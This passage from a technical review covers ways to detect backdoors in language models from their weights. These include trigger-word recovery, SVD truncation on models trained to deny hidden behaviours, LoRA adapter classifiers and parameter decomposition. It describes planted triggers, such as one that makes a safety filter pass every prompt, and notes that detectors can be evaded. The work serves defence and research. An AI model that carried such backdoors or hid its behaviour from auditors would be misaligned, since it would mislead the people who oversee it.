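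This is consistent with the detection rates above, because the two uses need opposite things from the data. An alarm on live traffic works best when the trigger is absent from the calibration set, so that its first appearance in the traffic falls outside the range. If the trigger was in the calibration set, as "2024" was, the range already includes it. Similarly, once the range has widened to include a triggered prompt, a second one like it may not raise an alarm, so the reported rates concern a trigger's first appearance.

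In an audit before release, by contrast, nobody is sending triggers yet, so the auditor runs a large set of texts through the model and reads those with the most extreme values along each direction. If one of the texts contains the trigger, it will probably be among the extremes. If none does, the direction found from the weights still contains the backdoor, but the texts at its extremes won't reveal it.

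Zhong and Raghunathan audited three public models in this way: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, and for each of about a thousand directions asked GPT-5.1 to summarise the ten conversations at either extreme in at most ten words. Then they counted keywords in the summaries. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in the summary, compared with 1 for OLMo and 2 for Llama. Llama had 64 directions about mathematics or formulas, compared with 23 for Qwen and 15 for OLMo. All three had a few about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which would be hard to guess from the models' documentation.

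These findings partly match the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The direction counts correctly pick out Qwen but do not separate OLMo from Llama. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so its directions could also be checked against their source. Midjourney prompts make up only about 0.1 percent of the data but produced three directions, while political content makes up between 1.74 and 3.74 percent and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and they recommend testing behaviour as the main check. That is a sensible way to confirm what an audit finds, but it doesn't help with what the audit misses. The lack of political directions shows that a topic can be in the fine-tuning data and still not show up in this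 audit.

### Exaggerating the change instead of searching for its trigger

Auditors can also use the SVD of a weight difference to alter the model and then question it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on a research forum, keeps only the strongest input-output pair of each ΔW and adds it back to the base model. The post tests this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, all fine-tuned with LoRA and then trained further not to admit to the behaviour. In many of these models, the weight differences have one gain much larger than the others. The idea is that the strongest pair contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to deny it, so removing the weaker ones should leave a model that admits to the behaviour when asked.

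The truncated model answers 15 general prompts, such as a request to name a habit it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeds if any guess is right. The success rate was 85 to 98 percent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but 18 to 38 percent, no better than existing methods, for models that had learned it from example conversations. Before being trained to deny the behaviour, the document-trained models had admitted it 59 percent of the time and the conversation-trained models only 10.5 percent, so truncation may only be restoring the model's earlier ability to report the behaviour.

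*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents the same truncation as showing that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes in a few directions. The forum post is more cautious and calls its explanation of the individual pairs unverified, and its further test supports that caution. On a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases, keeping one pair per matrix revealed none of them, and keeping two or three pairs revealed three, out of a possible ten guesses.

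Unlike looking for extreme texts, truncation needs no example of the trigger. But the model must be able to describe its behaviour or show it on a general prompt. On AuditBench, most of the failures were on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, such as data poisoning, while behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as deferring to the user, were easy to find.

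## Reading a trigger word from the weights of a fine-tuned model

WeightWatch raises an alarm once somebody types a trigger, and truncating a weight difference can make some models report a hidden behaviour, but neither method identifies the trigger words for an auditor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to read one of those words from the weight difference without running the suspect model. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and its main experiments use models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, which is very small for a language model today. The method returned a piece of the trigger in all 14 of the main tests.

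### The planted behaviour

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and the model learns to reply "Lima" regardless. A backdoored model learns to agree with the user's suggestion instead when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". When the backdoor works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all of 96 triggered test prompts and still answers about 88 percent of ordinary prompts correctly.

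The training data also contain decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers. Without them, a method could succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. Khilar also kept the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, fixed during fine-tuning. An older method finds trigger words by looking for rows of this table that fine-tuning moved unusually far. With the table frozen, any trace of the trigger has to be in the transformer's layers.

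### From a weight difference to one word

The method first subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's. The auditor can make the reference, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The method uses the weight differences ΔW only for matrices that take in a token's vector, which are attention's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrices. It scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and treats each layer's attention matrices and MLP matrices as separate sites, giving ten sites.

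To calculate how a weight difference at a given layer affects the word "ledger", the auditor needs the vector that represents "ledger" at that layer. The word's embedding is correct only at layer 0, because each layer adds to it. Khilar therefore runs the base model, which the auditor trusts, on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and "She explained that". He records the vector that enters each matrix at the token's position and averages it over the openings. For 50,000 tokens this takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect model.

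Each token k then gets a salience score at each site, the average over the site's matrices of

‖ΔW·x(k)‖

where x(k) is the token's typical input vector. The score measures how much the fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for that token. In terms of the SVD of ΔW,

‖ΔW·x‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

so every input direction counts in proportion to its squared gain, and nobody has to decide how many directions to keep. In the toy network, where ΔW = diag(0, 0, 0.5), a token with the vector (1, 1, 0) scores 0 and a token with the vector (1, 0, 4) scores 2. The hidden unit's word stands out at once.

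Real weight differences respond to every token to some degree, so the method next asks whether a score is unusual. It computes the same salience for pairs of clean fine-tunes, subtracting one from the other, and takes each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over the pairs. The standardised score is

z(k) = (salience of k − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "capital" has a salience of 8 in the suspect, and that its salience among clean pairs has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is then 1. Suppose "ledger" has a salience of 3 in the suspect, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 among clean pairs. Its standardised score is 8, so ranking by standardised score instead of raw salience moves "ledger" above "capital".

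Finally, the method keeps each token's highest standardised score across the ten sites, because a trigger may leave a trace at only one of them. It drops tokens that contain non-letter characters or have fewer than three characters, and returns the top remaining token. The tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

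### Why the method needs clean models for comparison

Khilar ranked all tokens by raw salience in each of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78. The raw score therefore mostly reflects the base model, whose geometry makes any fine-tune amplify much the same tokens.

Khilar's claim that the method recovers nothing without standardisation is too strong, given the paper's own results. An appendix gives results for an earlier version of the method, which used embeddings instead of the layer-by-layer vectors. The figures below are for that version using only the MLP sites.

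| Base model | Trigger token first, raw score | Trigger token first, standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 3 | not run |

The two SmolLM2 figures come from different sets of phrases. On three SmolLM2 models that Khilar scored both ways, the raw score found none of the triggers and the standardised score found all three. Raw scores can work on some models, but an auditor would not know in advance which ones. Standardisation makes the result dependable.

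The layer-by-layer vectors matter more when the trace lies deeper in the network than they do for ordinary backdoors. On twelve suspects that included some deeper cases, the method found an exact trigger token 7 times with the bare token and 10 times with the five openings. The other two answers with the five openings were the right word with different capitalisation. One opening did almost as well as five, so the choice of sentences doesn't seem to matter much.

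### How much 14 out of 14 shows

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger phrases, wrote down the whole procedure, and then tested it on new phrases that shared no words with the original ones. The method returned an exact trigger token for 8 of 8 backdoored SmolLM2 models and 6 of 6 GPT-2 models. It also succeeded on 6 of 6 Qwen models, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because even the clean Qwen models learned the task poorly. Chance cannot explain these results, since there were about 50,000 tokens to choose from.

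The 14 models contain only six different phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each phrase from different random seeds. All six phrases consist of two uncommon words and a colon at the start of the prompt. Khilar also points out that the GPT-2 phrases influenced the choice of layers to scan, so only the SmolLM2 results test the complete procedure on new material.

Another problem with the decoys is that "ledger" occurs in two of them, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", as well as in the trigger, while "tally" and "Basalt" occur in one phrase each. In the development phrases, each prefix opened 12.5 percent of the training prompts. If the same is true here, the model saw "ledger" on 37.5 percent of prompts and "tally" on 12.5 percent. A score that only detected words repeated in fine-tuning would then favour "ledger" whether or not the model had a backdoor.

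Repetition alone seems to lift a word most of the way up the list, judging by Khilar's controls for the phrase "Zenith protocol:". With the base model as the reference and no standardisation, the token "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" (a control that had apparently seen the same prefixes but always answered honestly) and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The backdoor adds something, because "protocol" still came first in all three models when Khilar used honest twins as the reference and standardised. In another test, on six phrases, a reference that already took prefixes into account reduced the successes from six to four, and the two misses were decoy words. An auditor should therefore treat a word found by this method as one that the fine-tuning made important, and then test whether it triggers anything.

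### A trace of the trigger

Finding the trigger word does not show which weights produce the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. Resetting layers cumulatively showed that the behaviour is stored redundantly across roughly the first eight layers. No block of four layers was necessary for it, and removing it required resetting 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The method can also return a trigger that no longer works. It still ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor in further training.

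A trace can still be useful. For six phrases on SmolLM2, Khilar deleted the returned token from every prompt before the model saw it. Average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. Editing the weights to remove the token's direction reduced attack success to 0.10, with a small loss of accuracy. A practitioner might first try another epoch of fine-tuning on clean data, but in a test on a different group of 17 models, this left attack success at 0.99.

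The same scores can also be used to detect whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar sets a threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model and reports that every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six clean models also exceeded it, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to the typical size for a clean model removed these false alarms and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

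These results come from one artificial task, one payload and small models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th by the raw score, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Other kinds of fine-tuning may leave less evidence of a trigger in the weights. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models learned five triggers at once, each a person's name that makes the model reply in a particular language. In all 15 combinations of name and training run, the name moved the residual stream furthest towards the language it triggers, but an analysis of the weights found no matching structure. The activations were easy to interpret because the experimenters already knew which names to type.

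### Classifying adapters from summary statistics

Most methods that look for backdoors by analysing weights alone report only whether one is present. They usually examine LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people share online and add to a public base model. A site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters cannot run each one on many inputs, so a quick check of the file would be valuable.

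Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five numbers from the change to each of the four attention matrices in one layer. These are the largest gain, the overall size of the change, the largest gain's share of all the gains, the entropy of the gains (low when a few dominate) and how extreme the largest entries are. A logistic regression weights the resulting 20 numbers and outputs a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three detectors correctly classified every adapter in a test on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per base model.

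Overall size was the weakest of the five numbers and measures of concentration did better, which fits the argument that a repeated trigger leaves a compact trace. But the most useful number differed between the three base models. The perfect score also comes from a narrow test, because the poisoned adapters in training and testing used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", at the same poisoning rates, though the test adapters came from different random seeds. The detector can evidently recognise a familiar attack recipe in a new adapter, but this test doesn't show how well it would do on a recipe missing from its training set. In practice, the auditor doesn't know the attacker's recipe.

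Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how well a statistic for detecting poisoned adapters carries over to other models. Lelle poisoned adapters that turn a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, so that a certain phrase makes the filter let every prompt through. The detector measures the size of the change to each matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and uses the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter. Lelle reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

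| Base model | AUC, spread of sizes | AUC, mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | at most 0.70 |

At 7 billion parameters, the random seed of a training run changed these numbers more than the poisoning did. The 0.65 is imprecise because it rests on only four clean adapters, but a detector that had worked perfectly on the smaller model should have done far better. Thresholds also did not carry over between adapters of different rank (the number of input-output pairs that LoRA may use for each matrix). The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. This is easier to fix, because the adapter's configuration file gives the rank. Lelle recommends the other detector, which runs the adapter on a set of short prefixes, because it worked on the 7-billion-parameter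 model with its old threshold.

Khilar assumes that a single word is the right thing to look for, and Lelle's experiments support this for some triggers but not all. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" responded to 96 percent of prompts with any RFC reference (RFCs are internet standards documents), but to only 17 percent with similar citations from other standards bodies. It had attached the behaviour to the token "RFC". The Llama model trained on the same phrase attached it to the word "per". A single-word method suits both cases, although "per" would have been hard to guess. With another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the model learned a feature that needed several tokens together. A method that scores one token at a time might still rank some of those tokens highly, but this isn't guaranteed.

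The TrojAI programme studied the problem on a larger scale. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran it to develop detectors for backdoors in image classifiers, language models and other networks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has one chapter on weight analysis and another on trigger inversion. According to Khilar, the report concludes that weight analysis works best on small models for which the defender has a reference set, and becomes much less reliable on large and complex ones. Lelle's result at 7 billion parameters is an example of this. Khilar also cites Huster and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on weights after subtracting a reference and observed that a model with spare capacity might hide poisoning well enough to escape such analysis.

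### Models that describe weight differences

A summary statistic reduces a weight difference to a few numbers chosen in advance. Some researchers instead train a language model to describe the difference in a sentence. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an extra LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes that model describe its own fine-tuning by answering the question "What topic were you trained on?"

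Goel and colleagues needed fine-tuned models with known answers to train the adapter, so they made 4,760. Each has a hidden topic, such as the NBA, which it brings up only when the user's message begins with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the adapter's answers on a five-point scale.

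| Test on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the suspect directly, without the adapter | 1.21 |
| With the adapter | 4.76 |
| With the adapter, trigger is an invisible character at the start | 4.66 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics, asked about news stories | 1.25 |

The adapter successfully reported the payload, naming the topic without being shown the trigger in use, even when the trigger was of a kind absent from its training. But on models that had learned news stories, an adapter trained on hidden topics did no better than asking the models directly, so the method needs an adapter trained on the relevant kind of behaviour.

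Goel and colleagues then trained adapters to report the trigger digits instead of the topic. On 100 test models for each of five base models, the adapters never gave the right code. Random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in 500, so the adapters did no better than chance. Goel and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that naming the trigger is harder than naming the topic. To name a topic, the model only has to produce a version of behaviour it already contains. To name the trigger, it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that satisfies it, which is like recovering a password from its hash.

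Khilar's success doesn't contradict this, because Khilar's triggers are words, and fine-tuning can leave a strong trace of a word in the weights. Goel and colleagues' models were also trained on wrong codes with the same wording, so only the three digits distinguish a real trigger, and Khilar's filter discards digits.

The extra adapter also runs inside the model being audited, so the auditor has to run an untrusted model. *LoRAcles*, an ICML 2026 paper, avoids this by training a separate language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them. Its training examples are easy to produce by fine-tuning many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents and then asking about those documents. The paper claims the best results so far on AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours used in the truncation experiments.

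It would be simpler still if a general-purpose model could read weights without special training. In a November 2026 blog post on "weight-space programming", Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this for small networks. For example, Astra worked out from one network's weights that it had learned to play Pong. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reports that in the group's test closest to an audit, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns. Sycophancy is also the payload in Khilar's models, but it should be harder to notice there because it depends on a trigger.

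Ahmed ran a separate test with another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude received every weight as text and had no tools. It correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles. It also answered CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and gave it as a best guess for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Claude still worked out from the weights which outputs belonged together, but it named them as if the classes were in their usual order, so all the names were wrong.

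Most of these are single runs on a different model from the one Takehi and colleagues used, so they don't refute the blog post. They do show an easily overlooked way for data to come back in, because the reader did its arithmetic on the weights but interpreted the results using public datasets it remembered. A hidden behaviour that resembles nothing in the reader's training would be the hardest to name. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra probably has these abilities because it learned from earlier experiments by people. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that read, repair and write weights, describes the capability as in its "infant phase".

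### What takes the place of data

Khilar's method uses less data than the classifiers or the trained readers. It needs no poisoned examples or collection of models with known backdoors, and it doesn't run the suspect model. It needs the base model, at least six clean fine-tunes of it (five for the comparison and one as the reference) and the five sentence openings. The clean fine-tunes need not share the suspect's task. In a test on six phrases, the method succeeded on all six whether the clean fine-tunes were on the same task or an unrelated one.

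The data-coverage limit still applies, but in a milder form. Khilar searches the model's vocabulary, a finite list that includes "ledger" even if "Quartz ledger:" never appears in ordinary text. Combining five openings with 49,152 tokens gives about 246,000 short inputs, and Khilar runs them all through the trusted base model. This covers every trigger whose effect shows up on a single word. There are too many phrases to list in the same way, so the method cannot directly search for a behaviour that responds to a topic, a date or a particular combination of common words.

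The method subtracts clean fine-tunes of the base model from the suspect model and takes each token's typical vectors from the base model, which the auditor considers safe to run. If the hidden behaviour came from pretraining, the base model has it too. The backdoor then cancels in the subtraction, as it would for WeightWatch, and the scores for its trigger look normal. The auditor would also be running a backdoored model to measure the vectors.

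Gaperon is such a case, as it has no clean earlier version to subtract, and the obvious substitutes don't help much. Subtracting another developer's model of the same shape doesn't work, because training from a different random start assigns the internal dimensions differently. An auditor could in principle train a set of clean models from scratch to learn what normal weights look like. The TrojAI conclusion refers to this kind of reference set, which is affordable for small networks but not for large language models.

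Goel and colleagues also mention adding a describing adapter to the base model itself and asking which of its behaviours would most concern its creators, but they leave this as an open question. They trained their adapters on thousands of fine-tuned models whose hidden topics they had chosen, and nobody has a similar collection of labelled behaviours that arose in pretraining.

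## How parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts

WeightWatch, Khilar's method and the truncated weight differences all need a second model whose weights they can subtract. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simple parts, needs only the model under study. An auditor could inspect these parts one by one, as with singular directions, but each part is more likely to be a real mechanism than a singular direction is. Choosing the parts still takes a lot of training text.

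### What makes one split better than another

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three requirements for the parts. They must add up to the network's weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each part should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank (few input-output pairs).

Dropping any one of these requirements would allow a useless answer. If the parts did not have to be simple, the whole network could count as a single part. That part would add up to the weights and be the only one any input needs, but it would explain nothing. If inputs could use any number of parts, every individual weight could be its own part. These parts would be very simple, but each input would need a huge number of them. If the parts did not have to add up to the weights, a researcher could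 invent a small separate network for each input.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the kind of part they are looking for with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. If all the network's weights are written as one long list of numbers, a part can include values anywhere in the list, so a single part can hold the whole fact. Changing the weights along that part changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but deleting the part has no effect on the output for any other input.

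### Two earlier versions

Braun and colleagues' attribution-based decomposition splits a network into parts that each have as many weights as the whole network. For each training input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, which is called the part's attribution. It then runs the network on the sum of the k parts with the highest attributions and adjusts those parts to match the original output. Two further loss terms train the parts to add up to the original weights and push the active parts towards low rank. The method found roughly the right parts in three toy networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function is spread over several neurons.

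This method could not have scaled to a language model. Storing a thousand parts would take a thousand times the network's memory. The researcher has to guess k, the number of parts an input needs, which the method is supposed to discover. The method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part, and these estimates can be wrong. The parts also came out too small, at about 90 percent of their true length in a toy model of superposition.

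In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) changed the method to deal with each of these problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each made of one input direction and one output direction. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents can be stored as 3,840 numbers. They trained a small function to score, from 0 to 1, how much each subcomponent is needed on a given input, rather than estimating importance from gradients. During training they scaled down the low-scoring subcomponents by random amounts and required the output to stay the same. A penalty kept the scores low, so training determined the number of parts in use and nobody had to choose k.

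The new stochastic method recovered five features packed into two dimensions, a kind of superposition that SVD cannot separate. The subcomponents matched the true directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within about 3 percent of the true ones in all four versions of the test. The method also corrected an earlier result. In the network with 100 functions, the attribution-based method had split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that are always needed together, which makes them a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen k. Their own method also has a sensitive setting, the strength of the penalty on the scores. When they set it too high, the output matrix again split into roughly one part per function.

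### The adversarial version and its loss terms

The current version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire released in May 2026. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent that takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result. Unlike singular vectors, the v's need not be perpendicular, and there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the leftover component, defined as the original matrix minus all the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ sum exactly to the original matrix.

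In the formulas that follow, a bold **x** marks every place where a training text enters. A separate network, the importance network, reads the activations that the model produces on **x** and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g_c(**x**) at each token position. A score of 0 is a prediction that a researcher could remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. A score of 1 is a prediction that any removal would change it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

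m_c(**x**) = g_c(**x**) + (1 − g_c(**x**))·r_c, where r_c is between 0 and 1

The mask therefore lies between the importance score and 1. If the importance is 0.3 and r_c is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. If the importance is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r_c is. The leftover component always has an importance of 0, so its mask r_Δ can take any value from 0 to 1. The model then runs with each matrix replaced by

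W′(**x**, r) = Σ m_c(**x**)·u_c v_cᵀ + r_Δ·Δ

Let f(**x**; W) be the model's predictions on the text, and let D be the KL divergence between two sets of predictions. A training batch has B texts of T tokens, and the decomposed matrices have N entries in total. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | mean over **x** of D(f(**x**; W), f(**x**; W′(**x**, r))), with r drawn uniformly at random | 0.5 |
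| Adversarial removal | the same, with r chosen to make it as large as possible | 0.5 |
| Importance | (1/BT) Σ g_c(**x**)ᵖ, summed over all subcomponents and positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | (1/BT) Σ s_c(**x**)·log₂(1 + s_c(**x**)), where s_c(**x**) is the sum of g_c(**x**)ᵖ over the batch | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ² | 10,000,000 |

The two removal terms make the masked model's predictions match the original's. For the adversarial term, an optimiser adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to find the removals that damage the predictions most. It carries the r values over between batches and improves them by a few steps on each, because starting afresh every time would take too much computation. The importance term pushes scores down so that each position uses few subcomponents. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, and at 0.4 the sum roughly counts the subcomponents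 with nonzero scores.

The frequency term is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one thing when the activation pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance term doesn't favour splitting such a subcomponent, since one half or the other would be needed as often as the whole. Suppose the subcomponent has importance 1 at eight positions in a batch. Before division by BT, its frequency penalty is 8·log₂9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each needed at four of those positions, reduces the penalty to 2·4·log₂5, or about 18.6.

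Only the leftover term contains no **x**, so it is the only term that depends on the weights alone. At the end of training, the average squared entry of the leftover was 0.0000024. Multiplied by its coefficient, this makes up about 24 of a total loss of 24.6. Every other term uses the text for the predictions to match or the importance scores, and usually for both. The scores come from an eight-layer transformer. By the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has more than 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model it helps to explain. It learned from the training text which parts are needed when, and no term in the loss tests its scores on any other kind of text.

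### Why every combination of unneeded parts has to be removable

Switching off all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output survives is not a sufficient test. In a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues, each training text gets an invented set of weights that makes the network produce the right output on that text alone. This part is scored 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. One last part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, is scored 0 on every text. The parts add up exactly to the original weights, each text needs only one of them, and the output is perfect when the others are off. But the result is a lookup table of the training set, which can be built without examining the network.

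A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test catches this. Let the network compute y = 2x, and let the training inputs be 1 and 3. The lookup table has a part of 2 for the input 1, another part of 2 for the input 3, and a last part of −2. On the input 1, the needed part alone gives the correct output of 2, and so do all three parts together. But if r keeps the part for the input 3 and removes the last part, the weight becomes 4 and so does the output. If r instead removes the part for the input 3 and keeps the last part, the output is 0. A decomposition with one part of 2 passes because that part is needed on both inputs, so there is nothing to remove.

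The same example shows why random removal is a weaker test. With r drawn uniformly, the typical error on the input 1 is about 0.8, while an optimiser would immediately find the error of 2. The gap widens as the number of parts grows, because errors from random removal mostly cancel, but an optimiser can make the errors all point the same way. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on random removal alone, the average case looked acceptable, but an adversary could find much worse ones.

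The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations of different texts. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and a different set explains it on another, running both sets together should still give the right output on each text, because each set only adds parts that the other text does not need. An auditor needs this property to build an account of the model from explanations of individual texts.

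### The decomposition of a four-layer language model

For the experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English-language text. They left the embedding table alone and decomposed the other 28 million parameters, which form 24 matrices. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens. That is about 13 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the number used to train the model.

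The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. The rest were "dead", with an average importance below one in a million. At an average token position, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, about 2 percent of those in use. They were spread unevenly across layers, with 92 in the last and 19 in the second. The next table gives the model's loss on held-out text under different masks, all without the leftover component. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

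| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

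Leaving out the leftover raises the loss by 0.01, so it evidently does little on ordinary text. Removing the parts labelled unneeded raises the loss more. The figure of 205 parts per position therefore corresponds to a loss of 2.94, which the model had reached after about an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents recovered about 10 percent of its training. They replaced every decomposed matrix at once and recovered between 8 and 27 percent. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently, and the models also differ enormously in size.

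### Parts labelled unneeded can matter together

The final test used a new adversary to search for the way of removing unneeded parts that most harmed the predictions. The more steps the adversary took, the worse the predictions became.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random masks gave a divergence of about 0.24 on an easier test that masked only some of the matrices. A model that guessed evenly among its 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, if these figures use natural logarithms as the losses appear to. A value of 40 therefore means that the masked model is confidently wrong. It resulted from removing only parts with low importance scores, while the parts scored 1 were untouched.

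Bushnaq and colleagues have a good reason not to want perfect robustness. In superposition, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 50 idle circuits each add 0.01 to some value and another 50 each subtract 0.01, so the noise cancels. An adversary who removes the 50 negative ones shifts the value by 0.5, even though the network wasn't using those circuits.

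This explains some of the damage, but probably not all of it. The evaluation makes the adversary use the same removal pattern for all 128 texts in a batch, to keep it from exploiting noise on particular texts. A pattern that ruins predictions across 128 texts looks more like a systematic flaw in the decomposition. However, the adversary has about 39,000 masks to adjust, so it may still have found some noise to exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically make. For an auditor, a low importance score is a useful guess about what a part does on ordinary text, but it can be wrong for a group of parts even when it is right for each part separately.

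### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to this method work on activations. A transcoder is a much wider network that replaces an MLP and is trained to produce the MLP's output from its input, with only a few units active at a time. A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer, while a cross-layer one also writes to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. At a given number of active units, parameter decomposition raised the loss less, under all three ways they counted the units.

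They call that comparison arguably unfair, because they had trained their method to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders only to match each layer. So they trained new transcoders on the final output as well. In this training, each transcoder can take as input either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders below it. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders.

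| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
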